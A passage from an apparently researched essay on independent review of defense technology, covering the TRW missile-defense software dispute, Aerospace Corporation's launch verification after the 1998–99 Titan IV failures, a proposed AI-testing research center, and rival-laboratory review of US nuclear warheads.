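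In January 1999 the team reported essentially the same results as TRW. It found the software well designed and working properly, but fragile because performance could fall sharply if the reference data didn't match the real objects. It also predicted that the software would succeed in an upcoming interception test if the targets deployed as expected.

Nobody found out whether the prediction was right. In April 1998 Boeing had become the contractor in charge of the whole system. GAO noted in a later report that Boeing therefore had to choose between Raytheon's kill vehicle and one from another part of Boeing. It chose Raytheon's, which shows that a contractor doesn't always favor its own product. As a result, TRW's software never had to guide anything to a target.

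### Checking the method but not the claim

The five scientists verified that TRW's method produced this ranking from these inputs. But TRW made the broader claim that its software could recognize a warhead from what the sensor had recorded. That was true only if Boeing's processing was faithful to the raw recordings, the chosen third was a fair selection, and TRW could have made its predictions without knowing the answer. The scientists assumed all three without checking them.

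The team started from signals the contractors had selected, so it would have matched TRW's result whether the contractors had chosen fairly or kept only the seconds of data that suited them. A match is therefore no evidence about which they did. Better scientists working from the same signals would have faced the same problem.

GAO concluded that neither Nichols nor the team had "definitively proved or disproved" TRW's claim. GAO did not resolve the question itself because it lacked the engineers and computers to process the raw signals.

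A member of the team defended its use of the contractors' data on the grounds that Schwartz hadn't accused them of tampering with the raw data or using inappropriate reference data. That seems fair for a fraud inquiry, which tests particular accusations. But it's a poor defense if others then treat the findings as a verdict on the software, and to some extent they did. Justice relied mainly on the two technical reviews when it decided in March 1999 not to join the suit. It also gave weight to a letter from the Army command that held the contract, but that letter cited the same two reviews and added that a research contract of this kind required only the contractor's "best efforts". A second Army office advised Justice to stay out, though its attorney on the case hadn't read either review.

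### Postol's charges and the replies

Theodore Postol, the MIT professor, heard about Schwartz's claims, analyzed the flight himself, and wrote to the White House in May 2000 with much stronger accusations. According to GAO, he said that the warhead and decoys showed no differences the sensor could use, so the simplest decoys would defeat the system. He also alleged that the program office and its contractors had tampered with the data and cut the number of decoys in later tests to hide this, and that the Phase One team's analysis was faulty.

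The record doesn't support all of this. GAO found that the contractors had disclosed the main results and limitations, though in stages and in vague terms such as "success". The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that GAO found no fraud. On the physics, GAO consulted Mike Munn, Lockheed's chief scientist for missile defense in the 1980s. He thought that warheads and decoys probably do look different in infrared, but that perhaps nobody yet knows how to predict the differences. His view undercuts Postol's claim that the objects were indistinguishable, but it offers little support for a program whose software depended on predicting those differences.

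The program had planned to use all nine objects in the first two interception tests, but flew only the mock warhead and one large balloon. Officials said they were following the advice of an independent panel to prove that they could hit a simple target before adding complications. This was sensible engineering, since several programs had repeatedly failed to hit anything. But one senior official objected because the system needed fuller testing, and Raytheon was confident that its vehicle could handle all nine objects. Boeing and TRW wanted fewer objects, partly because some decoys had not performed as expected in IFT-1A and might not do so again. That was also a reason to doubt the software, because an enemy's decoys might behave unexpectedly too, or do something its developers had not simulated.

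The Phase One team's director told GAO that the team reports the technical truth, whatever the program office might want to hear. Justice officials said they had no reason to doubt the team's independence. But officials at the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society regarded its members as "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical, and recommended panels that include both supporters and critics. The program official who commissioned the review said he wanted people who already knew the subject and could work quickly.

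A critic on the panel couldn't have got more out of the processed data than the five scientists did, but he might have refused to sign anything until someone produced the raw recordings. The two scientific bodies conceded that the critics' panel would probably have taken longer and cost more.

When GAO's report appeared, the Pentagon and the contractors told the Los Angeles Times that it was irrelevant because the department had since chosen a different design. That choice makes the question about TRW's software moot, but it doesn't help evaluate the next program whose developer supplies the evidence.

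### Does it matter who pays the reviewer?

Reviewers may favor whoever hires them, and there is unusually good evidence on this from outside defense. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and chose and paid those auditors themselves.

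The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers made unannounced visits to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so the difference didn't come only from choosing more honest auditors.

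The experiment is strong evidence that the terms on which auditors work affect their verdicts. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid them, because the factories also lost the power to choose their auditor and the auditors knew that someone might check their work.

The government, rather than Boeing, paid Nichols and the Phase One team. But the program office commissioned both reviews, and it had its own reasons to want good news, whereas the regulator in Gujarat wasn't building the factories. Moving the payment from a contractor to a program office may therefore achieve much less than moving it to someone with no stake in the result.

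Other differences make the Gujarat rules hard to copy. An engineer can cheaply take another chimney reading the next day, but repeating a space flight is expensive. A state with hundreds of factories can assign auditors at random, while few people have both the security clearance and the expertise to judge warhead-recognition software. The repeat measurement is the easiest part to borrow. After IFT-1A, it would have meant having a second group redo all the processing from the raw recordings, which is roughly the job Nichols thought would take two weeks.

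### When Congress asks the contractor

The public knows about this because members of Congress asked GAO to investigate. GAO read the contractors' reports and briefing charts and interviewed people at Boeing, TRW, Raytheon and Nichols. Even with the request from Congress, the program office took about four months to release key documents.

A similar inquiry might now be harder. On November 20, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on how federal contractors deal with Congress. Its main demands, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding to Congress* (2026), are that companies coordinate their answers with the White House and federal agencies and withhold any communications that the White House considers privileged. Higham's *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (2026) quotes the order as covering any congressional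 request "respecting the contractors' communications or work with the executive branch". The order also covers subcontractors, as TRW was. Agencies are to make the main contractor responsible for its subcontractors' compliance, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring attached to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones, though Higham notes that the penalties aren't automatic. In *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (2026), the law commentator Jessica Tillipman argues that contractors must choose between risking the survival of their business now and facing contempt proceedings later. The threat is worst for a company whose product has only one possible buyer.

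It's unclear how much the order would obstruct a technical inquiry. Executive privilege protects confidential deliberations, and a sensor's raw recordings seem unlikely to qualify. But GAO also needed to know what the contractors had told the program office and when, and the White House could now try to withhold communications of that kind. Congress could challenge a privilege claim in court, but that might take years. It's also unclear whether a request from GAO, which works for Congress but isn't a committee, would count as a congressional request.

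An engineer in Schwartz's position could still sue, since the order concerns requests from Congress, not lawsuits. But Army legal officials told GAO that fewer than 10% of False Claims Act cases succeed when the Department of Justice, which is also part of the executive branch, does not join them.

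## Rocket launches checked by a federally funded center

One of the five scientists who reviewed TRW's warhead software worked for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company in El Segundo, California. Aerospace operates a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) whose main job is to help the military buy and launch satellites. For this work, it has far better access than the five scientists had. Its engineers build their own models of a rocket, read the manufacturer's records and process their own data from the flight. They also find out quickly if they were wrong, because they can see whether the satellite reaches its orbit.

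### An adviser with something to sell

In 1954 the Air Force urgently wanted ballistic missiles. According to a declassified document from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that runs American spy satellites, neither the Air Force nor industry had enough expertise to manage the work. The company Ramo-Wooldridge supplied that expertise by recruiting scientists and engineers from universities, industry and research laboratories. It became the Air Force's main technical adviser on the Atlas missile and later advised on the Titan and Thor missiles.

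In 1958 Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products, a manufacturer, and the new company later shortened its name to TRW. The Air Force's adviser now belonged to a firm that could sell it hardware. Congress questioned whether a for-profit company should hold "an intimate and privileged position", as quoted by Astronautics Now, a space history site. Even if the advisers were honest, the firm's competitors had good reason not to show them designs.

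Congress and the Secretary of the Air Force recommended a separate nonprofit, and the Aerospace Corporation opened in 1960. Ray Johnson, its vice president for launches, described its origins and methods to a House committee in *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson, Vice President, Space Launch Operations* (2003).

The Air Force had faced this problem before with RAND. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995) describes how RAND began in 1946 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. Douglas's rivals distrusted the arrangement, and Douglas came to dislike it too because it suspected the government was denying it contracts to look fair. RAND became an independent nonprofit in 1948.

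### The rules for a federally funded center

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, sets the government's rules for these centers, known as FFRDCs. An FFRDC must meet a special long-term need that agency staff or ordinary contractors can't meet as effectively. It gets special access, including to suppliers' trade secrets. In return, it must be objective, independent and free from organizational conflicts of interest, and must disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. The government doesn't intend it to use that access to compete with private firms.

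The sponsoring agency's agreement with the center lasts at most five years. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the agency can renew it for up to five more after a periodic review. The head of the agency makes the final decision, according to a summary in SamSearch's *FAR 35.017-4*.

The center's access to rocket designs depends on the restrictions placed on it, because a company can more safely show its designs to engineers who will never build a rival rocket. The Office of Technology Assessment also gives a reason for not making such engineers federal employees, who could find it hard to judge equipment their own boss had ordered. That was much of the trouble at Newport.

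But these rules separate a center from the sellers more than from the buyer, because the same agency signs the agreement, assigns the work, reviews the center and decides whether to keep it. Some FFRDCs, including nuclear weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos, also have their own designs to defend.

### How Aerospace checks a launch

Aerospace can begin its checks while a rocket is still a concept. Its specialists build and maintain their own models and check whether the results match the contractor's. A separate model is useful mainly because it is less likely to contain the contractor's mistakes. To test software, the company has its own copies of flight electronics, which The Aerospace Corporation's *Software Testing, Independent Modeling, and Testbed Development* describes as "flight-equivalent".

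The staff also read the paperwork for thousands of components, procedures and tests, and resident engineers follow the hardware from the factory to the launch pad. Some faults appear only in the records. Crosslink, Aerospace's magazine, gave two examples in 2007 from a review team that Aerospace leads. Workers had dropped a rocket nozzle off a pallet and later installed it, and the analysis that cleared it for flight had left out dynamic loads. On another motor, the manufacturer had lined half of the exit cone with one tape and half with another. The tapes differed by up to a factor of two in some mechanical properties, and nobody had worked out the effect. A solid-fuel motor burns only once, so engineers can't settle such questions by test-firing the motor that will fly.

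When a test gives a strange result, Aerospace looks for the cause. Ellen Pawlikowski, then the NRO's deputy director, describes one such case in *Mission Assurance*. An engine bearing had failed in several test firings. Aerospace's experts traced the failures to low pressure in a gearbox and a change to a weaker material. The Air Force then screened the engines waiting to fly and replaced bearings where necessary.

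Reviewers rate the remaining risks on a scale, published in Crosslink, where "low" means roughly a one-in-1,000 chance of trouble and "high" means at least one in ten. The low ratings must be engineering judgments, because confirming a one-in-1,000 failure rate statistically would take nearly 3,000 launches without a failure, and Aerospace had worked on just over 600 by 2003.

The last step is to decide whether the rocket is ready to launch. Johnson told the committee that someone must show that the rocket is fit to fly, and that a lack of proof that it will fail isn't enough. Aerospace's engineers report their findings through their managers to the company's president. Aerospace then sends the Air Force a letter on the rocket's readiness, separate from anything the builder submits. The Air Force commander in charge of space systems hears from Aerospace, the builder and several others before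 deciding whether to go ahead.

After the flight, Aerospace processes its own copy of the rocket's data. Cheng and Smith explain that every abnormal reading goes into a database and an expert has to account for it, even if the launch succeeded. This gives Aerospace many more chances to find faults than if it examined only failed launches.

### The cuts of the 1990s

In the early 1990s Congress reduced Aerospace's funding, and the company made its first layoffs. The Space Review's *The third shoe* reports that the Air Force also lost 30% of its civilian staff that decade, and that an assistant secretary limited every program office to 50 people, however complicated its work. In the middle of the decade the Air Force's space center dropped most of its independent launch reviews to save money, according to Crosslink.

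Between May 1998 and April 1999, the Air Force launched four Titan IV rockets from Cape Canaveral, and three of the missions failed. In August 1998, one rocket broke up 41 seconds into flight. SpaceDaily's *Titan Accident Report Released* (1999) attributes the breakup to electrical shorts in a wiring harness with damaged insulation. On April 9, 1999, two stages of another rocket failed to separate fully because workers had wrapped tape around a connector that was supposed to pull apart, as Energy Daily's *Sticky Tape Downed Titan 4* (1999) explains. Three weeks later, a wrong number in the software ruined a third mission. Including the satellites, the losses came to nearly $3 billion.

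Bad luck is a poor explanation for this run of failures. The Air Force put its historical launch reliability at 94% to 95%, in a news release that Spaceflight Now published as *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999). At 95%, three or more failures would occur in about one of every 2,000 sets of four launches. That figure somewhat overstates the case against bad luck, since people noticed this run because it was so bad.

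It is harder to show that the cuts to oversight caused the failures, because a lot else changed at the same time. In *Launch failures*, Wayne Eleazer puts more blame on the Air Force's decision, around 1990, to give its launch bases to a command that wanted launches to become routine military operations. One officer hoped that a history major could run a launch. The four Titans were supposed to fly within 12 months to prove that launches could be routine, and Eleazer argues that managers overlooked known wiring faults to stay on schedule. The Los Angeles Times (1999) also reported that an independent panel had found the space division of Lockheed Martin, which built the Titan, skimping on quality controls to cut costs.

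Rough comparisons with NRO and commercial launches don't clearly favor independent review. The NRO kept its reviews when the Air Force dropped most of its own, yet the rocket that broke up in August 1998 was carrying an NRO satellite. In the same period, Boeing's first two Delta III rockets failed on commercial launches, which didn't have the government oversight that military launches had. Eleazer takes such failures as evidence of what happens without independent review. But cuts to military oversight can't have caused them, so they also suggest that the whole industry was in trouble, and new rockets often fail anyway.

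### A number that nobody tested

The loss of April 30, 1999, is better evidence because investigators traced how one error got through every check. The engineer Nancy Leveson analyzes their report in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*. The rocket cost $433 million and carried a Milstar military communications satellite that cost about $800 million.

The rocket's upper stage, the Centaur, had a software filter that kept the stage from reacting to fuel sloshing inside the satellite. The satellite's manufacturer had since decided that the filter was unnecessary, but Lockheed Martin kept it for consistency with earlier flights. In February 1999 an engineer was assembling more than 700 constants for the flight software. The file he needed had disappeared, so he started from another one and typed in five of the filter's values by hand. For one of them, he entered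 an exponent of zero instead of one, which made the value −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476.

With that value, the filter reduced the measured roll rate to about zero, so the Centaur's software didn't detect that the stage was rolling and sent the wrong commands. The stage began to tumble and used almost 85% of its steering fuel during the first coasting period. It left Milstar in a useless orbit that rose no higher than about 3,300 miles, instead of the intended 22,300 miles.

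Several groups had a chance to catch the mistake:

| Check | What it examined | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's designer | Printed lists of constants | The lists used different number formats, and he overlooked the exponent |
| Lockheed Martin's quality staff | The sign-off report | They checked only that it had the right signatures |
| Lockheed Martin's simulation laboratory | The flight software | It used the correct design values, not the ones typed in |
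| Analex, Cleveland office | The filter's design | Its documents contained the correct value |
| Analex, Denver office | The flight software and the format of the constants | It used default filter values, and compared the wrong number with a copy of itself |

Analex was the contractor for independent verification, a check by people who hadn't built the software. Its engineers carried out their assigned tasks correctly, but the plan, which Lockheed Martin and the government had approved, didn't include testing the filter with the constants that would be used in flight. Analex and Lockheed Martin each found afterward that testing with those constants would have exposed the error. Lockheed Martin's laboratory had been built to run tests with them, but after years of corporate mergers its engineers didn't know that.

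A week before the flight, a Lockheed Martin engineer at the launch site noticed that the roll rates were much too low and left a voicemail for the designers in Denver. The designers talked to her supervisor but didn't ask to see the data, and decided that a recent change to the flight file explained the low rates. On launch day, another engineer saw the low rates and checked the gyroscopes. The gyroscopes passed because the checking program also used default constants.

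Aerospace was supposed to help the program office monitor the software's development and testing. But the office had cut that support by more than half since 1994, and none of its own staff worked full-time on the Centaur software, which it considered "mature" and "stable". The cuts very plausibly contributed to the loss, because Leveson finds that nobody understood the whole process, and an outside engineer with access to every company's work might have understood it.

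Still, restoring the lost staff might not have been enough. Johnson told Congress that Aerospace sends its readiness letter before any launch, so it presumably sent one for this rocket. Several competent groups had already checked the software, and a few more engineers testing it with default values would also have found no problem. Someone had to track the actual flight file from the designer to the rocket. An agency would leave a similar gap if it tested an AI model under one set of instructions and deployed it under another.

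### What the Air Force restored

The president asked for an explanation of the failures, and General Larry Welch, a retired head of the Air Force, led the main inquiry, the Broad Area Review. It finished in November 1999 with 19 recommendations. Johnson summarized its central finding as a lack of disciplined engineering, made worse by "a premature dismantling of government oversight capability". Welch's group wanted clearer responsibility for each launch, more government engineers and a return to independent reviews.

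The Air Force brought the reviews back in 2001, with a permanent team that had an annual budget and reported directly to the commander. Earlier teams had disbanded after each mission and often reported too late for anyone to fix a problem cheaply. The permanent team usually starts on a satellite two years before launch and on a rocket one year before. Aerospace's list of good practice now begins with testing hardware and software the way they will fly, which would have saved the Milstar satellite.

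Launches have gone much better since then. In 2007 Crosslink described an "unprecedented" run of successes since 2001. *Space Force is Forgetting Recent History*, an opinion article in The National Interest, later counted nearly 100 national security launches without a failure. If reliability were still 95%, the chance of 100 straight successes would be less than 1%, so military launches almost certainly became more reliable. But 100 straight successes are only enough to support a claim that reliability is at least about 97%.

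### Why did launches improve?

The restored checks are only one possible explanation for the good run of launches. Manufacturers also made their own reforms. Boeing (1999) announced that it was acting on an outside committee's recommendations for its rockets, including better systems engineering and more focus on quality. The military also replaced the Titan IV with newer rockets, the Atlas V and Delta IV. The new rockets can't be the whole explanation, because the good run began while older rockets were still flying.

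The government also changed its contracts. Under the earlier fixed-price deals, a company that spent less on checking kept the savings. Pawlikowski explains that under the new contracts, the government paid a fixed price for each launch, with a bonus for success, and separately covered the cost of keeping engineers and facilities available, so a company no longer had to pay for careful work out of its profit.

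Nobody can separate these effects using the launch record alone, because the changes overlapped. The individual findings are more persuasive. Reviewers found the bearing, the dropped nozzle and the mismatched tape, and the contractor or the government acted on each finding. These examples don't prove that any of those rockets would have failed, and they come from Aerospace and its customers, who naturally prefer to describe successes. But they show that the reviews found real defects that the builders had missed or wrongly accepted. Nobody could say the same of Newport's peacetime tests.

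### One customer for the checker too

Aerospace depends on the military almost as much as a weapons contractor does. The Department of Defense supplied $363 million of the $379 million it received in fiscal 1994, or about 96%. Most of the department's money for FFRDCs comes from the budgets of the programs they work on, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, so the programs under review help pay for their reviewers. Aerospace has some real protection because it has its own management and no product to sell, but this didn't prevent the cuts of the 1990s.

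The more serious danger seems to be that a sponsor can buy less checking rather than pressure a center into a false verdict, as the program office did with the Centaur software. It can also take work away altogether, as happened when the Institute for Defense Analyses, another FFRDC, lost its test work for the Pentagon.

Aerospace also has little competition. It runs the only FFRDC chartered to verify launches of national security satellites, which makes it hard for the Air Force to seek a more favorable opinion elsewhere. But few outsiders can check Aerospace's work. Even the independent team that the Air Force restored in 2001 gets its technical leadership and ten full-time members from Aerospace.

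Critics have long complained that FFRDCs pay people more than the civil servants who work beside them. Congress limits what the department can spend at the centers, and GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1995) examined how Aerospace had used a $15.5 million fee from the Air Force. But Aerospace looks fairly cheap compared with a failed launch. Milstar and its rocket cost about $1.23 billion, so preventing one such loss roughly every three years would have covered the cost of the entire company at its 1994 size, including its work beyond launch verification.

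The bigger drawback of verification may be the time it takes. The Aerospace Corporation's *Ensuring Faster Access to Space* acknowledges that the process has traditionally been time-consuming. The corporation's engineers had worked with SpaceX for six years when the Falcon 9 flew its first national security mission in December 2018, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2018).

Aerospace can't stop a launch. Johnson said the Air Force "relies heavily" on its assessment, but the commander makes the decision. This has some merit because a reviewer who gets no credit for a successful launch might object to every small risk. In one case Crosslink describes, a contractor couldn't fully trace a motor's design back to a qualified version. The review team studied 11 sets of motors and judged the changes reasonable. The launch went ahead with a raised risk rating and succeeded. Advice can also displace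 better checks. Before an Atlas failure in December 1981, according to Eleazer, retired Aerospace officials were pressing for untested changes to the rocket. The resulting meetings helped distract the program office from a simple engine inspection that would have found the fault.

A center that prevents failures also removes the most convincing evidence that it is needed. Crosslink warned in 2007 that budget-cutters might stop seeing the need for the reviews as the failures of the 1990s grew more distant.

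### Fewer centers, or a new one for AI?

That pressure returned in a different form in March 2026, when the Ronald Reagan Institute, a policy organization, recommended that the Pentagon review its laboratories and FFRDCs to make sure they aren't developing things that companies already sell. Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to the proposal, told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* that the government should help private industry rather than compete with it. He also said that "you always need independent experts" and that testing remains necessary.

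His exception matters for evaluation because a second model of a rocket is supposed to duplicate the contractor's. The government may well be wasting money when a laboratory spends it on a product that a startup already sells, but a reviewer who treated all overlap as waste would cut the work that makes an independent check possible.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, proposes another FFRDC, under the Department of Commerce, in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The center would study AI models, test them for security risks and develop standards. The main argument is that an FFRDC can attract staff more easily because it can pay more than the civil service and offer researchers the freedom to publish. New PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers five times as much.

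A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million. Testing existing models is much cheaper than training new ones, but it still takes millions of dollars of computing a year.

A center would have difficulty keeping up with AI companies. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, and companies may replace a model several times in that period. A center could not spend anything like the six years on a model that Aerospace spent with SpaceX. It could still build lasting expertise in testing models, even if each model soon became obsolete.

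The sponsor would matter too. Commerce doesn't buy strike-planning software, so its center would have less reason than a military one to want a good result, but it would have no automatic right to see the military's classified systems. The Software Engineering Institute has deep experience with AI and already works for the buyer, so its position is closer to Aerospace's, including its dependence on one sponsor. Neither center would get the feedback that Aerospace gets from a launch unless somebody recorded how each AI system performed in use and sent the results to the people who had approved it.

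## Nuclear warheads reviewed by two rival laboratories

The Aerospace Corporation checks other companies' rockets but doesn't build any. For nuclear warheads, the United States goes further and pays for two complete design laboratories that can each do the other's job. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia National Laboratories handles the rest, including the radar, the firing system and the electrical safety devices. All three are FFRDCs, and they work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency within the Department of Energy.

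### Two designers for one customer

Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs. The government opened Livermore in 1952, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. A second laboratory also reduced the risk of designers' blind spots, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Livermore had instructions to work on different designs from those at Los Alamos, and its first few designs failed their tests. In the thesis *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis describes an informal rule against duplication between the two laboratories and support in Congress for competition.

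The laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. They reviewed each other's work less often, mostly after a failed test, because explosive tests settled most arguments. The United States carried out 1,032 such tests between 1945 and 1992. But a rival's review could be decisive, as when Los Alamos showed that Livermore's idea for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb wouldn't work.

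Rivalry also encouraged bold promises. In 1956 Teller told a Navy-sponsored meeting that a much lighter one-megaton warhead was feasible within five years. When someone asked whether this could help the Navy's planned submarine missile, he replied, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* describes the episode as a turning point for the laboratory, which designed the W47 warhead for the Polaris missile.

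### The safety device that produced duds

A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which starts the nuclear reaction. Designers want the weapon to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that sets off the explosive at a single point won't cause a significant nuclear explosion. Livermore hadn't achieved this for the W47 warhead when the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1958. Without tests, it couldn't develop a safer design, so it added a mechanical device to keep the warhead safe until it was armed.

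Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) explain in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* that the device corroded and failed to finish arming in many of the warheads the laboratory sampled. A large fraction of the W47s would therefore have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. No engineering repair looked workable, so Livermore replaced the primary, the fission bomb that triggers the rest of the warhead, with one already known to be one-point safe. Livermore then needed a nuclear test to certify the new combination.

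Sampling of stored warheads, not a review by Los Alamos, revealed this fault. It was fixed only after the warhead was in service, so for part of the 1960s the Navy relied on warheads that included many undetected duds.

The Navy also had a misleadingly good test result. In May 1962 the submarine USS Ethan Allen fired a Polaris missile with a live W47, and the warhead worked. Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history site, calls this the only complete test of an American ballistic missile, from launch to nuclear explosion. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, and even a dozen successes with new warheads wouldn't have revealed a fault that developed with age.

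### Mistakes the rivals had in common

Miller and colleagues listed 15 weapon systems, including the W47, that needed explosive tests after deployment to identify or resolve a problem. These were about a third of the designs deployed since 1958. Testing revealed the problem in three-quarters of the cases. The experts had thought each weapon was adequately tested when it entered service.

The two laboratories shared some errors. Six Los Alamos designs and one from Livermore were unexpectedly sensitive to radioactive aging. Tests of aged versions of Livermore's W45 and Los Alamos's B43 produced only half the expected yield. Both laboratories could calculate how fast the radioactive material decayed, but both had underestimated the decay's effect on a working weapon, so each was much less likely to catch the other's mistake.

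Calculations could also mislead a single laboratory. In 1959, two accidents with high explosive killed six people at Los Alamos. During the nuclear test moratorium, the laboratory changed the explosive in its W52 warhead, using computer calculations and non-nuclear experiments. Its scientists were so confident in the new design that they didn't test it when nuclear testing resumed in 1961. The W52 entered the stockpile in April 1962, and a later test produced only a fraction of the expected yield. Los Alamos successfully tested a redesign within three months.

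The W80, a cruise missile warhead, produced a similar surprise many years later. Non-nuclear tests at low temperature had found nothing wrong. But in a nuclear test at low temperature just before deployment, the primary's yield was too low to have set off the second stage.

Miller and colleagues used this history to argue that the country had to keep testing. They had a strong case, but they were also Livermore managers defending a program that their laboratory depended on. Congress had asked for a study by Ray Kidder, another Livermore scientist. The laboratory made him available and had Miller prepare a separate report. Kidder's *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* recommended a program to prepare the country to keep its weapons reliable without explosive tests. Congress got two views from one laboratory largely because it had asked for a scientist by name.

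### Sandia's long argument about fires

Sandia had no complete rival, and the laboratories' best-known safety dispute was about Sandia's part of the warhead. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Sidney Drell concluded that a single switch prevented one of them from exploding. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons also crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968.

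After Thule, a military committee set stricter limits on the risk of accidental detonation, and Sandia formed a group under Stan Spray to burn and crush weapon components. The group found that electronics become unpredictable in a fire. Heat can char a circuit board until its insulation conducts electricity, and melted solder can reconnect a broken circuit.

By 1972 Sandia's engineers had developed a remedy based on three principles. First, a barrier isolates the parts needed for detonation from stray electricity. Second, a switch called a strong link lets current through only after it receives a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Big Think explains that a wrong signal permanently locks the strong link in its safe position. Third, a part called a weak link breaks early in an accident and leaves the weapon unable to detonate. It might contain a material that melts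 well before the barrier or the strong link fails.

The remedy took much longer to reach the older weapons. *Reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US*, an account based on published histories and interviews with two participants, describes how Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, required the new safety features in all new designs. He and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, also wanted to refit the weapons already in service. Sandia's managers objected that this would take money from research and imply that the laboratory had been imperfect. In 1974 the two men sent a written warning to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons program. Don Cotter, an official there who had once worked at Sandia, responded, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

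Peurifoy could refuse to approve the release of new weapons that lacked the safety features, but he had no such power over the weapons the military already held. The first bombs with the new electrical protection entered the stockpile in 1976. Between 1975 and 1990, Spray and his colleagues showed burned circuit boards to more than 5,000 people outside Sandia, but did not get the older weapons withdrawn. In September 1980, a bomber carrying 12 nuclear missiles caught fire in Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles.

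In 1988 a review panel under Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, criticized the handling of one of these weapons, the SRAM-A missile, and got much the same response. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in 1989, and Peurifoy briefed him for 30 minutes. Glenn took the matter to the secretary of energy, who raised it with Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense. The Washington Post published articles about the problem in spring 1990. That June, Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert, 16 years after Fowler's letter.

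Newport had defended its torpedo, but Sandia's engineers found and thoroughly documented the fault in their own laboratory's work. They had access, competence and a fair amount of independence, but for most of those years they lacked someone with authority over the older weapons who was willing to act.

### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee then asked three physicists, led by Drell, to investigate further. Their December 1990 report drew on new computer modeling that suggested some deployed warheads were less safe in an accident than their designers had believed. The panel recommended that the whole stockpile have Sandia's electrical protection and an explosive much harder to set off by accident, which Sandia and Los Alamos had been recommending since 1972.

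Cheney made the removal of the SRAM-A permanent that month, but the government didn't rebuild all the other weapons to the panel's standard. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* reports that by 1995 neither the military nor the Department of Energy thought it worthwhile to replace warheads for extra safety. The group, which is critical of the laboratories, agreed. It argued that new designs would be less reliable because nobody could test them, and that testing and production carried their own dangers. The objection is reasonable, since a safety measure in the W47 damaged that warhead's reliability.

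### A yearly verdict without explosions

The United States stopped explosive testing of its nuclear weapons in 1992. In 1995, President Clinton wanted to negotiate a treaty banning such tests and ordered a yearly report on whether the weapons remained safe and reliable. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how Los Alamos prepares its part.

Each winter, the director of Los Alamos appoints a "red team" of experts from all three laboratories to challenge the laboratory's assessments. The team reads drafts, questions the staff and reports to the director in August. Four teams from Livermore use their own methods and computer models to assess the four weapon types that Los Alamos is responsible for, and they brief the director the same month. By the end of September, the director signs a letter that must include a judgment on whether the country needs to resume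 explosive testing. Livermore's full written reports don't arrive until December.

Livermore and Sandia also assess their own weapons. The head of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, sends a separate letter with advice from retired nuclear experts.

The current law, published by Counsel Stack, gives these letters unusual protection. The secretaries of defense and energy can add comments, but they must send each report to the president "without change" by February 1. The president must forward everything to Congress by March 15. If the president doesn't, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the defense committees themselves by the end of March. A rule like this would have helped the physicist who found the faults in Newport's magnetic exploder in 1939.

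The law requires each laboratory to have a red team that includes people from the other two. It is less strict about teams from the competing design laboratory, which NNSA "may" set up and so could also drop. If NNSA does set them up, they must have access to all the data from past explosive tests and inspections of stored weapons, and must do their own calculations. The five scientists who reviewed TRW's software had nothing comparable.

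The directors certified every weapon type each year from 1997, as the Union of Concerned Scientists (2006) noted, and the two secretaries told the president that explosive testing was unnecessary. The laboratories find problems and repair or replace the affected parts, which may be why the warheads keep passing. But a director also has a reason not to be the first to report a serious loss of confidence, because under Clinton's policy that could be grounds for leaving a test ban treaty. Outsiders can't tell how much this affects the certifications because the law requires the submissions to be classified.

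### Comparing the margin with the uncertainty

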